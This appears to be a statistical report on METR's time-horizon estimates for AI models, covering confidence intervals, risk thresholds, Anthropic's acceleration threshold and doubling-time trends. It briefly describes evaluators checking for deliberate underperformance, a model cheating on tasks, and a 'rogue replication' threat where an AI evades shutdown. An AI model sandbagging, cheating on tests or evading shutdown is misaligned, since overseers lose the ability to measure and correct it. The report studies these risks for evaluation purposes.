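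Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on five of the six tasks and tied on the other, but this doesn't prove that it is the better model, because the six tasks are not a fair sample. A proper comparison has to include every task, since Opus 4.5 had a perfect score on the other 28 public tasks and Opus 4.6 could only tie or do worse on those.

The correlation ρ also depends on which two models are compared. Models with similar strengths will share most of their errors, while a model that has improved sharply on one kind of task will share fewer with its predecessor. A single value of ρ for the whole chart is therefore only a rough guide.

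### How a paired bootstrap works

Instead of guessing the correlation, an analyst can measure the difference between two models directly. Miller recommends this for ordinary benchmarks: subtract one model's score from the other's on each question, then calculate the standard error of those differences. If the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the formula in the same article gives one half.)

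In one of Miller's fictional examples, two models score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 maths questions, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Their 95% intervals overlap slightly. If their scores across questions have a correlation of 0.5, the paired interval for the difference is 1.2 to 3.8 points, which excludes zero. Pairing sometimes helps much more. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Wang (2025) showed that it can make a comparison several times more powerful.

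Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages, but allows for it when the estimator or the sampling scheme is complicated. Time horizons involve both. METR has published the code behind *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and an analyst could adapt its bootstrap as follows:

1. Choose two models that METR tested on the same version of the suite, and keep the tasks that both attempted.
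2. Use the same redraw of families and tasks for both models, but redraw each model's attempts separately, since the models don't share chance variation between attempts.
3. Record the ratio of the two horizons in each redraw. The middle 95% of the ratios is the interval for the lead.

If that interval excludes 1, the lead is significant at the 5% level.

The toy suite from earlier shows the difference this makes. It has two 16-hour tasks, a code speed-up and a security puzzle. The first model passed 2 of 8 attempts at the speed-up and 6 of 8 at the puzzle. Suppose a second model passed 1 and 5, and did as well as the first on the one-hour tasks. To keep the example simple, only the mix of 16-hour tasks changes.

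| 16-hour tasks in the redraw | First model | Second model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task once | 16 h | 9.8 h | 1.6 |
| Code speed-up twice | 6.7 h | 4.6 h | 1.4 |
| Security puzzle twice | 167 h | 34 h | 4.9 |

The ranges overlap heavily, from 6.7 to 167 hours for the first model and 4.6 to 34 hours for the second, yet the first model leads in every row. With separate redraws, the first model might get the code speed-up twice while the second gets the security puzzle twice, and the second would appear five times better. METR redraws separately for each model, so anyone who wants an interval for a lead has to calculate it.

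A paired bootstrap requires results for both models on the same suite. When METR introduced TH1.1, it retested only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 estimates, so many older models can be compared fairly only on TH1. Comparing one model's TH1 figure with another's TH1.1 figure can create or hide a gap because the tasks and testing software differ.

The ratio is also undefined in any redraw where a curve never falls to 50%. Comparing the models' success rates at a fixed task length, such as four hours, avoids this problem because every fitted curve has a value there. It also keeps the comparison within the range of lengths METR has tested.

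*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples of results from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The same check would be useful for time horizons. An analyst could split one model's attempts at each task into two halves and run the paired bootstrap on them. If the halves often differed significantly, something would be wrong with the method.

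### GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In April 2026, critics on a public forum argued that METR's intervals were too wide to separate models with plainly different abilities. They cited GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. The two models' intervals overlap substantially, though the critics considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet obviously much more capable.

A METR staff member agreed in the comments that the intervals are large, but said they mostly reflect uncertainty about the task suite, so differences between models are generally significant. The staff member thought the fix was probably a better way to present the uncertainty.

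Two models' confidence intervals can overlap even when one model is significantly ahead. GPT-4's TH1.1 horizon is 3.5 minutes, with an interval of about a factor of two either way. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's interval is similar, the two overlap as long as its horizon is below about 14 minutes. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead would be statistically significant from about 9 minutes if the errors in the two estimates are independent, and from about 7 minutes if their correlation is 0.5.

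"Generally significant" is also compatible with Kwa's advice to ignore small leads. METR's chart runs from seconds to many hours, so two models picked at random usually differ by far more than a factor of two. But models released within a few months of each other often don't, and those comparisons attract the most attention.

The critics' case is also stronger because both models date from when horizons were a few minutes long, and Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. They calculated each model's chance of success at seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. At every length, the increase from a model with a 4-minute horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon was much smaller than the other increases between models.

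In this flat region, a small and uncertain difference between two models' success rates can produce a large and uncertain difference between their horizons. For models of that period, a paired comparison of success rates across the whole suite would be more informative than a comparison of horizons. It would also reflect any advantage on tasks of an hour or more, which are well beyond either model's 50% horizon. Even that comparison might not match the critics' sense that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously better, which presumably comes from using it for many kinds of work, because METR's tasks cover only some of them.

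The same critics predicted that METR would find Claude Mythos Preview significantly better than Opus 4.5 but not Opus 4.6. METR published its estimate the following month, and the intervals fit the prediction. If Mythos Preview's horizon is 16 hours, it is three times as long as Opus 4.5's, which is a significant difference even if the errors are independent. It is only 1.3 times as long as Opus 4.6's, and Opus 4.6's interval extends so far upward that the difference would not be significant under the approximate test, however correlated the errors are. Cotra wrote when Opus 4.6 came out that it is "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels at the current range."

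### Picking the leader from many estimates

So far, each comparison has involved two models chosen in advance. News about AI more often concerns whichever model has the highest estimate, and that estimate is probably high partly because of luck. It will tend to overstate the model's horizon even if METR's method is right on average for every model.

Suppose five models have the same true horizon, and each has an interval from half its estimate to double it. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the highest of the five estimates will typically be about 34% above the true value. With ten models, it will be about 47% above. This overestimate comes from the errors specific to each model, because shared errors move all the estimates together and leave their order unchanged. It therefore shrinks as the correlation rises.

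Testing every pair creates a similar problem. If five models are equally able, there is a nearly 30% chance that at least one of their ten pairs will show a "significant" difference at the 5% level. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For ten pairs with a correlation of 0.5, it raises the ratio needed from 2.0 to 2.7. The *evalci* library includes such corrections for comparing many models.

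Part of Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 on METR's TH1 may have been luck. Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had published on TH1, 2.1 times GPT-5's. When METR moved to TH1.1, both horizons rose, but the ratio fell to 1.5. This would happen if Opus 4.5 had been partly lucky in how well the old tasks suited it, but a single case can't rule out other explanations, such as a change in the kinds of tasks.

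Because the two suites share 155 tasks, some of the luck could have carried over. The best way to test an apparent leader is to run it and its closest rival on tasks that weren't used to identify the leader. It also helps to choose the comparison before testing. A developer that commits to comparing its new model with the previous version makes only one comparison, so the ordinary 5% threshold applies.

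## When can an interval place a model above or below a risk threshold?

Comparing a model's horizon with a fixed threshold is simpler than comparing it with another model's horizon, because only one of the two numbers is uncertain. A 95% interval wholly below the threshold supports the claim that the model has not reached it, and one wholly above supports the claim that the model has passed it. An interval that includes the threshold supports neither claim.

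On TH1.1, Claude Opus 4.5 has an interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. This interval places the model above a one-hour threshold and below a 40-hour threshold. It can't place the model above or below an eight-hour threshold, even though the point estimate, 5 hours 20 minutes, is well under eight hours.

A model can therefore be called not yet dangerous only if the upper end of its interval is below the threshold, and dangerous only if the lower end is above it. The point estimate alone is not enough for either claim. Suppose the threshold is 20 hours and two models both have a point estimate of 10 hours, one with an interval of 7 to 14 hours and the other with an interval of 4 to 60. Only the first model can be placed below the threshold, because the second model's interval extends past 20 hours.

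### How much confidence a verdict needs

A safety claim concerns one direction only, so it needs a one-sided bound. Only 2.5% of the redraws lie above the upper end of METR's interval, so saying that a horizon is under it is a claim at 97.5% confidence. Someone content with 95% could use a lower figure. If the upper end is k times the point estimate, and the redraws above the point estimate roughly follow the upper half of a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, then

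upper bound = point estimate × k^(z/1.96)

where z is 1.28 for 90% confidence, 1.64 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%.

The right level of confidence depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Clearing a dangerous model could lead to serious harm, while flagging a harmless one delays a release or pays for unnecessary safeguards. Call the cost of a missed danger M, the cost of a false alarm F, and the probability that the model is over the threshold p. Clearing the model has an expected cost of pM, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, so flagging is cheaper whenever

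p > F/(F + M)

If missing a danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a 5% chance of danger is enough to flag the model. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%, which is roughly the cutoff a reader applies by looking only at the point estimate.

When the interval straddles the threshold, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If a developer may release a model unless tests show that it is dangerous, a wide interval favors the developer. If the developer must show that the model is safe, a wide interval blocks the release and gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests. METR has applied the stricter standard in at least one review. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, in part because a staff survey provided little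 evidence about the overall level of risk.

### Mythos Preview against a 40-hour threshold

METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Suppose a regulator sets a risk threshold of 40 hours, one working week. The upper end of the interval is above 40 hours, so the model doesn't qualify as safe at 97.5% confidence. The lower end is far below 40 hours, so the results don't show that the model is dangerous either.

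Treating 16 hours as the point estimate, k is 3.4, and the formula gives these upper bounds:

| One-sided confidence | Upper bound | Below 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 h | yes |
| 95% | 45 h | no |
| 97.5% | 55 h | no |
| 99% | 69 h | no |

The bound reaches the 40-hour threshold at about 93% confidence, so about 7% of the redraws lie above it. If 7% were the probability that the model is over the threshold, the regulator should flag the model when a missed danger is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

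But 7% is only a share of redraws. Estimating the probability that the model's horizon exceeds 40 hours also requires a judgment of how likely that was before the test. With the same interval and the same share of redraws, a horizon above 40 hours would be less likely for an unremarkable update of an older model than for a model from a much larger training run.

The 7% also depends on treating "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16. If the best fit were 25 hours and the upper end of the interval stayed at 55, the share above 40 hours would be about 12%.

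Saturation weakens the figure further. With a slope of 0.6, similar to Claude Opus 4.6's, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 41% of attempts at 30-hour tasks, the longest in TH1.1, and a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 54%. TH1.1 has far too few long tasks to detect this gap of about 13 percentage points.

### How METR cleared GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR has used time horizons to assess two risks. The first is that AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise causes a very rapid rise in AI capabilities. The second is "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources to run independently of people and evades attempts to shut it down.

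In August 2025, METR concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create either danger. It defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, which had multiplied the horizon by about 1.5 on TH1. Another improvement of that size would raise GPT-5's point estimate from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours 25 minutes, and the upper end of its interval from 4 hours 41 minutes to about 7 hours.

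METR also looked for signs that the measured horizon was too low. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found the earlier definition circular, because a verdict limited to small improvements doesn't address how large the next improvement will be. The new report therefore covered the following six months, assuming no exceptional breakthrough or jump in computing power.

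The measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Each bootstrap redraw produced a horizon for the model and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR used that rate to project the horizon forward to April 2026, starting 60 days before the release date in case OpenAI had already been using a model this capable internally. The 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons was 13 hours 25 minutes.

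METR believed that most reasonable versions of this projection would stay under 20 hours, and that a model would need a longer time horizon than that to cause a catastrophe in either way. The safety claim therefore correctly relied on an upper end, that of the forecast rather than the current estimate.

Going from "under 20 hours" to "low risk" was a judgment and had no confidence interval. METR argued that agents with such a horizon would still fail at least half the time on projects like rebuilding a Flash video game by playing with it, and would be unreliable on day-long tasks. A tenfold speed-up would also leave people almost no time for checking, because reviewing and correcting code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time it takes to write it. Finally, agents did worse in real settings than on benchmarks. Some could solve hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic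 errors when stocking a vending machine.

METR then checked whether it had underestimated the model:

- Counting cheating as success raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks instead raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Doing both gave 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours.
- The model failed all ten attempts at two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, with one partial success. An early version of the model made six of the attempts.
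- An imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, so the suite could still register scores well above the model's.
- A review of 81 records of the model's reasoning found no sign of deliberate underperformance.

The ten failed attempts may provide little more evidence than two would, because a model tends to pass or fail the same task every time. Ten failures would be very unlikely if the model had an independent, even chance on each attempt, but a model that could do half of all such projects would fail two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time.

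The most generous scoring poses a bigger problem for METR's verdict. METR wrote that a horizon of 5 hours 15 minutes "still seems far from concerning", but that refers to the point estimate. The upper end of the interval, 17.4 hours, is already above the worst case METR had projected for April. METR's main projection multiplied the upper end by 2.3, and the same multiple would turn 17.4 hours into about 40, twice the level METR treated as safe. The verdict therefore depended on the choice of scoring as well as on the interval. METR had good reasons to prefer the stricter scoring, since it judged the cheating unambiguous and had searched for faulty tasks only among failures, which biases the horizon upward.

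It also relied on statements from OpenAI that METR didn't verify, including confidential information about the 20-hour bound. OpenAI came to a compatible conclusion under its own framework, stating that the model did not reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement.

Later results suggest that such a verdict can soon be out of date. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the standard scoring gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, below the projection's worst case for April. But the interval ran from 5 to 40 hours. If METR had applied the 20-hour level from November 2025, the horizon alone could not have placed the model below it. The projection also covered only OpenAI. By February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval that extended up to 66 hours.

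### Anthropic's threshold of two

The same rule applies to thresholds unrelated to task length. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that AI automation is the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

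METR had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff before it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated the acceleration at about 2x and would not have been surprised by figures nearer 1.3x or 3x, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, labels that range a "CI", but it expresses the METR team's judgment and has no 95% confidence level. The statistical intervals come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

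| Estimate of the speed-up | Central value | Range | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 | values that would not surprise METR |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | uncertainty in each model's score |
| AECI, other analysis choices | – | 1.1 to 2.9 | estimates under different assumptions |
| AECI, all developers' models | 1.4 | – | – |

Every range in the table runs from below two to above it. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the 95% interval understates the uncertainty. METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to Anthropic's fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If that pace was faster than the average METR used, the policy's ratio is lower than METR's.

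The condition about causes is easier to meet because it requires only plausibility. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes Anthropic's public position in its August 2026 risk report, which was that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa quotes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

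The upper end of the interval has to be below two to support the claim that the company is below the threshold. A central estimate just under two isn't enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Cotra argued on November 6 that METR's findings put Anthropic over the threshold. The main interval doesn't establish this for observed progress, because its lower end, 1.5, is below the threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, however, an expectation is enough. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that at the start of November the company said future models might soon meet the threshold but current ones had not. On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing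 that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

That wording lets a company act before the lower end of any interval passes two, which suits a warning threshold if missing the danger is worse than a false alarm. The wording also makes the company's conclusion hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

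### Can other evidence rule out the upper end?

When METR published its TH1 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, it said it did not believe the interval's upper end, over 20 hours, reflected what the model could do, and it attributed the high figure to a shortage of long tasks. If that argument holds, evaluators could still judge a model to be below a risk threshold that falls inside its interval.

Outside evidence can in principle lower the upper end of an interval, because it acts like a second estimate. Suppose experience with Opus 4.5 on other work had also suggested a horizon of about 5 hours, give or take a factor of three. If the errors in that estimate were unrelated to those in METR's test, averaging the two on a logarithmic scale, weighted by their precision, would lower the upper end from 20 hours to about 12. TH1.1 later gave the model almost the same upper end, so METR's doubts about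 the 20-hour figure were justified.

It is hard to find other evidence whose errors are unrelated to those in METR's estimates. Other coding benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks that software can score, so if METR's suite gives a misleading result for a model, they may too. Expectations can also be wrong. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Using them to dismiss the high upper ends of intervals would have been premature.

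Joel Becker of METR was more cautious about Opus 4.6 itself. In Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, he said of the model's very wide interval, "I think that's real uncertainty."

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap that large matters if the threshold concerns real research, but it isn't a reason to think the interval's upper end is wrong as a measure of performance on METR's tasks. If the gap justifies shortening the horizon for real work, it shortens the lower end and the point estimate too. METR had also already used the gap between benchmarks and real work to argue that a 20-hour horizon was safe, so using it again to lower the upper end would count the same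 evidence twice.

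## Does the growth trend survive the uncertainty in single estimates?

Between GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 50% horizon grew more than 20,000-fold, so a twofold error at either end hardly changes the estimated growth rate. This is METR's main defense of its wide intervals. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, says the most important numbers in the original paper were the doubling time and the date when the trend would reach one month of human work, not any particular model's horizon. He adds that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds.

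### Why the slope is better known than the level

To estimate the doubling time, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × (release date in years)

Here b is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 12/b months. An error that doubles every model's horizon adds 1 to the left side, which raises a by 1 and does not change b. For example, four models released six months apart have a doubling time of six months whether their horizons are 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours or 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours.

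Such an error does change the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon. If every estimated horizon is ten times too long, the trend appears 3.3 doublings further ahead than it is. With a doubling time of seven months, it would reach a horizon of one month of human work about 23 months later than the estimates suggest.

Errors that differ from model to model partly cancel when a trend is fitted. Suppose 12 models are spread evenly over six years, the true doubling time is seven months, and each estimate has an independent error with a 95% range of a factor of two either way. The standard error of the growth rate b is the standard error of one estimate (0.51 doublings) divided by the standard deviation of the release dates (1.9 years) and by the square root of 12, which gives 0.08 doublings per year. The growth rate itself is 1.7 doublings per year, so the 95% interval for the doubling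 time is 6.4 to 7.7 months. The upper end of that interval is 1.2 times the lower end, while the upper end of the interval for each model's horizon is four times the lower end.

Kwa and colleagues found a somewhat wider interval in practice, 166 to 240 days around an estimate of 207. Real errors are partly shared across models. For example, if the long tasks in a suite happen to be unusually hard, the strong models' horizons fall but GPT-2's doesn't, which flattens the trend line.

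The long-run estimate also holds up when analysts change the method. Kwa and colleagues report that it isn't sensitive to the regularization, the task weights or the type of regression. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of the human times, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons changed much more. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot* says that many success curves other than the logistic still produce an exponential trend. Nguyen and Fithian criticize other parts of the method but don't challenge the exponential growth. They note that the method doesn't build in the trend, because it doesn't use release dates to fit the horizons.

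### The estimates so far

The first row of the table comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the others come from METR's release post for TH1.1. The post gives no intervals for the last two rows.

| Suite | Models released since | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 (original paper) | 2019 | 6.8 months | 5.5 to 7.9 months |
| TH1 (January 2026) | 2019 | 6.4 months | 5.3 to 7.3 months |
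| TH1 | 2023 | 5.4 months | 4.2 to 6.9 months |
| TH1.1 | 2023 | 4.3 months | 3.5 to 5.3 months |
| TH1 | 2024 | 3.6 months | – |
| TH1.1 | 2024 | 2.9 months | – |

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss also estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months from the TH1.1 data, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. Moss warns that this interval is too narrow because the fit treats the human times as exact. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months across TH1.1 and TH2.

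Estimates of the doubling time range from 2.9 to 6.8 months, mostly because they cover different periods. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.4 with a doubling time of 6.8 months, 7 with one of 4.3 months, and 18 with one of 2.9 months.

### Errors that grow with task length

An error distorts the trend if it affects long tasks more than short ones. Kwa argues that even such an error wouldn't change the doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. But he also relays an objection from his METR colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so if METR systematically misjudges their length, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

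Kwa's argument works for the whole record and Cunningham's for the last year or two. Suppose horizons seem to go through n doublings in some period, but the error at the end makes the final horizon k times too long compared with the first. Then

true doubling time = measured doubling time × n/(n − log₂ k)

From GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, time horizons doubled about 14.4 times in seven years, or once every 5.8 months. If the estimate for Opus 4.6 is twice the true value, the doubling time becomes 6.3 months. From o3 to Opus 4.6, released about ten months later, horizons doubled only 2.6 times, or once every 3.9 months. The same twofold error would change that doubling time to 6.4 months, close to the long-run pace.

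An error that large is quite possible, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1. Some known errors also affect recent models most. The regularization mistake did until METR fixed it, and noise in the human times does too. Alexander Barry's correction for this noise cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% but barely changes o3's, which lengthens the doubling time between the two models from 3.9 months to 5.2.

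The error could also understate growth, if METR's fastest people tended to get the hardest tasks. This possibility is untested, and ErnestScribbler's finding that doubling times change by less than 10% doesn't cover it.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people could distort the measured growth rate. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with estimated human times, and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own suite. They suggest that SWE-bench Verified may underestimate how long its easier problems take, because its times assume an engineer who already knows the code. That would make weak models' horizons too short and growth look too fast.

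### Changing the suite or the period changes the trend

When METR moved from the TH1 suite to TH1.1, the doubling time since 2019 barely changed, from 196 days to 197. For models since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131. That is about 20% shorter, which makes the growth rate 26% higher, though METR's post describes progress as 20% more rapid.

The long-run figure could not have changed much. METR hadn't retested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so both lines share those three points, and the rise since 2019 is so large that changes in the later points have little effect.

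METR attributes the faster recent trend on TH1.1 to lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models, but the old models seem to matter more. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on TH1 and 6.5 times on TH1.1. About four fifths of that difference comes from GPT-4, whose estimate fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, so much of the apparent speed-up doesn't reflect anything METR learned about recent models. GPT-4's horizon is also particularly uncertain, because tasks in that range are about equally hard for models despite their different lengths.

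The new doubling-time estimate for models since 2023 is 131 days, just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the old and new task suites share most of their tasks. METR also used fewer models for TH1.1.

A trend that runs across TH1.1 and TH2 has an extra source of error, because the same model's horizon may differ between the two suites. If horizons on TH2 were 1.5 times as long as on TH1.1 for every model, switching suites would add 0.6 doublings that don't reflect real growth, unless METR corrected for the difference using models tested on both.

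The doubling time is more uncertain when the trend is fitted over a short period. With five models spread over one year, a true doubling time of four months, and the same independent errors as before, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 2.8 to 6.9 months, which covers nearly every estimate in the table. If half the error variance is shared across models, the interval narrows to about 3.1 to 5.7 months.

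METR's intervals for the trend also don't account for chance in which models are included, because the bootstrap doesn't resample the models. One developer may have happened to release an unusually strong model near the end of the period, or METR may have happened to skip one. This has little effect on a trend fitted over seven years, but a single model can determine the slope when the trend covers only one year.

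Short-term estimates of the doubling time have therefore been unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Five months later, METR's fit to TH1 models since 2024 gave 109 days, shorter than the figure for either year, presumably because it included newer models such as Opus 4.5.

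Doubling times can also be reported for the wrong period. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the TH1.1 release, gives a doubling time of four months for 2024–25 and three months for 2025 alone, but in METR's release those figures are for models since 2023 and since 2024, respectively. The post also points out that METR's original suggestion of a faster trend in 2024 was based on just six models.

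### Four curves that fit the past equally well

The calculations so far assume that horizons grow exponentially, with a constant doubling time. Moss tested this assumption by fitting four curves to models' ability over time. On Moss's scale, a straight line means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic curve means growth speeds up, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off.

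All four fit the TH1.1 data about equally well, judged by their predictions of results left out of the fit, but they give very different forecasts. The table shows Moss's average dates for the 50% horizon to reach one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
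| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Each interval is calculated as if its curve were right, so none of them includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. Someone who reads only the first row would put the 125-year date within a range of less than two and a half years.

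A small bend in the trend is hard to see in the data but has a large effect on distant forecasts. If a 12-hour horizon doubles every four months, it reaches one month of work (167 hours) in about 15 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 13 months. Reaching 125 years of work, or about 250,000 hours, takes 57 months with the constant doubling time and 31 months with the shrinking one.

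A METR commenter replied that the older data, which go back to GPT-2, would probably favor the straight line or a power law that bends slightly upward. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still predicted about equally well. But these models put a visible kink in the trend that a single smooth curve doesn't fit well. Moss thought two straight lines joined around the release of OpenAI's o1, in late 2024, might fit better, but didn't test this.

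METR's own comparison of growth curves covered models up to March 2025. On its page of estimates, METR says an exponential fits those models much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data give very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to forecast with an S-curve, but it isn't evidence that growth won't level off, and Moss's saturating curve fits the past as well as the others do.

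Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, because a fully general AI would have no limit on its horizon. He says there is little data on how strong this effect will be. In one forecasting model from the AI Futures project, changing the parameter for this effect can move the arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

### Which claims about growth hold up?

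Fast growth over several years is well supported. Even if the estimate for Opus 4.6 were ten times too high and the one for GPT-2 were correct, horizons would still have doubled about every 7.6 months. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on messier and less messy tasks. METR has also found exponential growth in other fields, though horizon lengths differ greatly between fields. This evidence comes from tasks with clear success criteria, and growth could be slower in ordinary work.

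There is also weaker evidence that growth has been faster since about 2024. On TH1, the confidence interval for the doubling time of models since 2023 includes the long-run value of about 6.4 months, so the difference could be chance, but on TH1.1 the interval excludes the long-run value. Kwa and colleagues had found that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), and *METR Time Horizons* notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024.

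The 80% horizon complicates this. It used to grow at the same rate as the 50% horizon, doubling every 204 days in the original paper. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observed that it seems to return to its earlier, slower growth after o3. The figures roughly agree, since the 50% horizon was 4.6 times the 80% horizon for o3 on TH1 and is 10 times for Opus 4.6. If o3's ratio is the same on TH1.1, the 80% horizon doubled only about every seven months between the two models, while the 50% horizon doubled every four. A success curve that is too shallow raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one, so the true pace is probably between the two. A doubling time of three to five months since 2024 is a reasonable reading, but "three months" alone is too precise.

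Horizon estimates are too uncertain to show whether growth has sped up in the last few months. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon more than twice as long, which suggests a doubling time of about two months. But the interval Cotra gives for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 hours, which would mean no growth, to 66 hours, which would mean a doubling every three weeks. The 3.6-month doubling time in Kinniment and colleagues' update doesn't establish an acceleration either, since it falls between METR's two TH1.1 estimates from January.

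Evidence for a very recent acceleration has to come from other sources. METR used a capability index and internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but it says much of the internal data had several plausible interpretations.

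## How do evaluators, developers and the press cite these estimates?

METR reports a 95% interval with its estimates, but other people often leave out the interval when they repeat them. In December 2025, METR gave the point estimate and the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 in the same sentence. Two weeks later, the introduction to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gave only "4 hours and 50 minutes".

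The table compares what METR published with what others made of it.

| Model and date | METR's figures | Repeated as | Interval given? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | tdo: 2 h 17 min | no | ahead of Grok 4 and o3 |
| Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | AXRP: 4 h 50 min | no | none, the episode explains the method |
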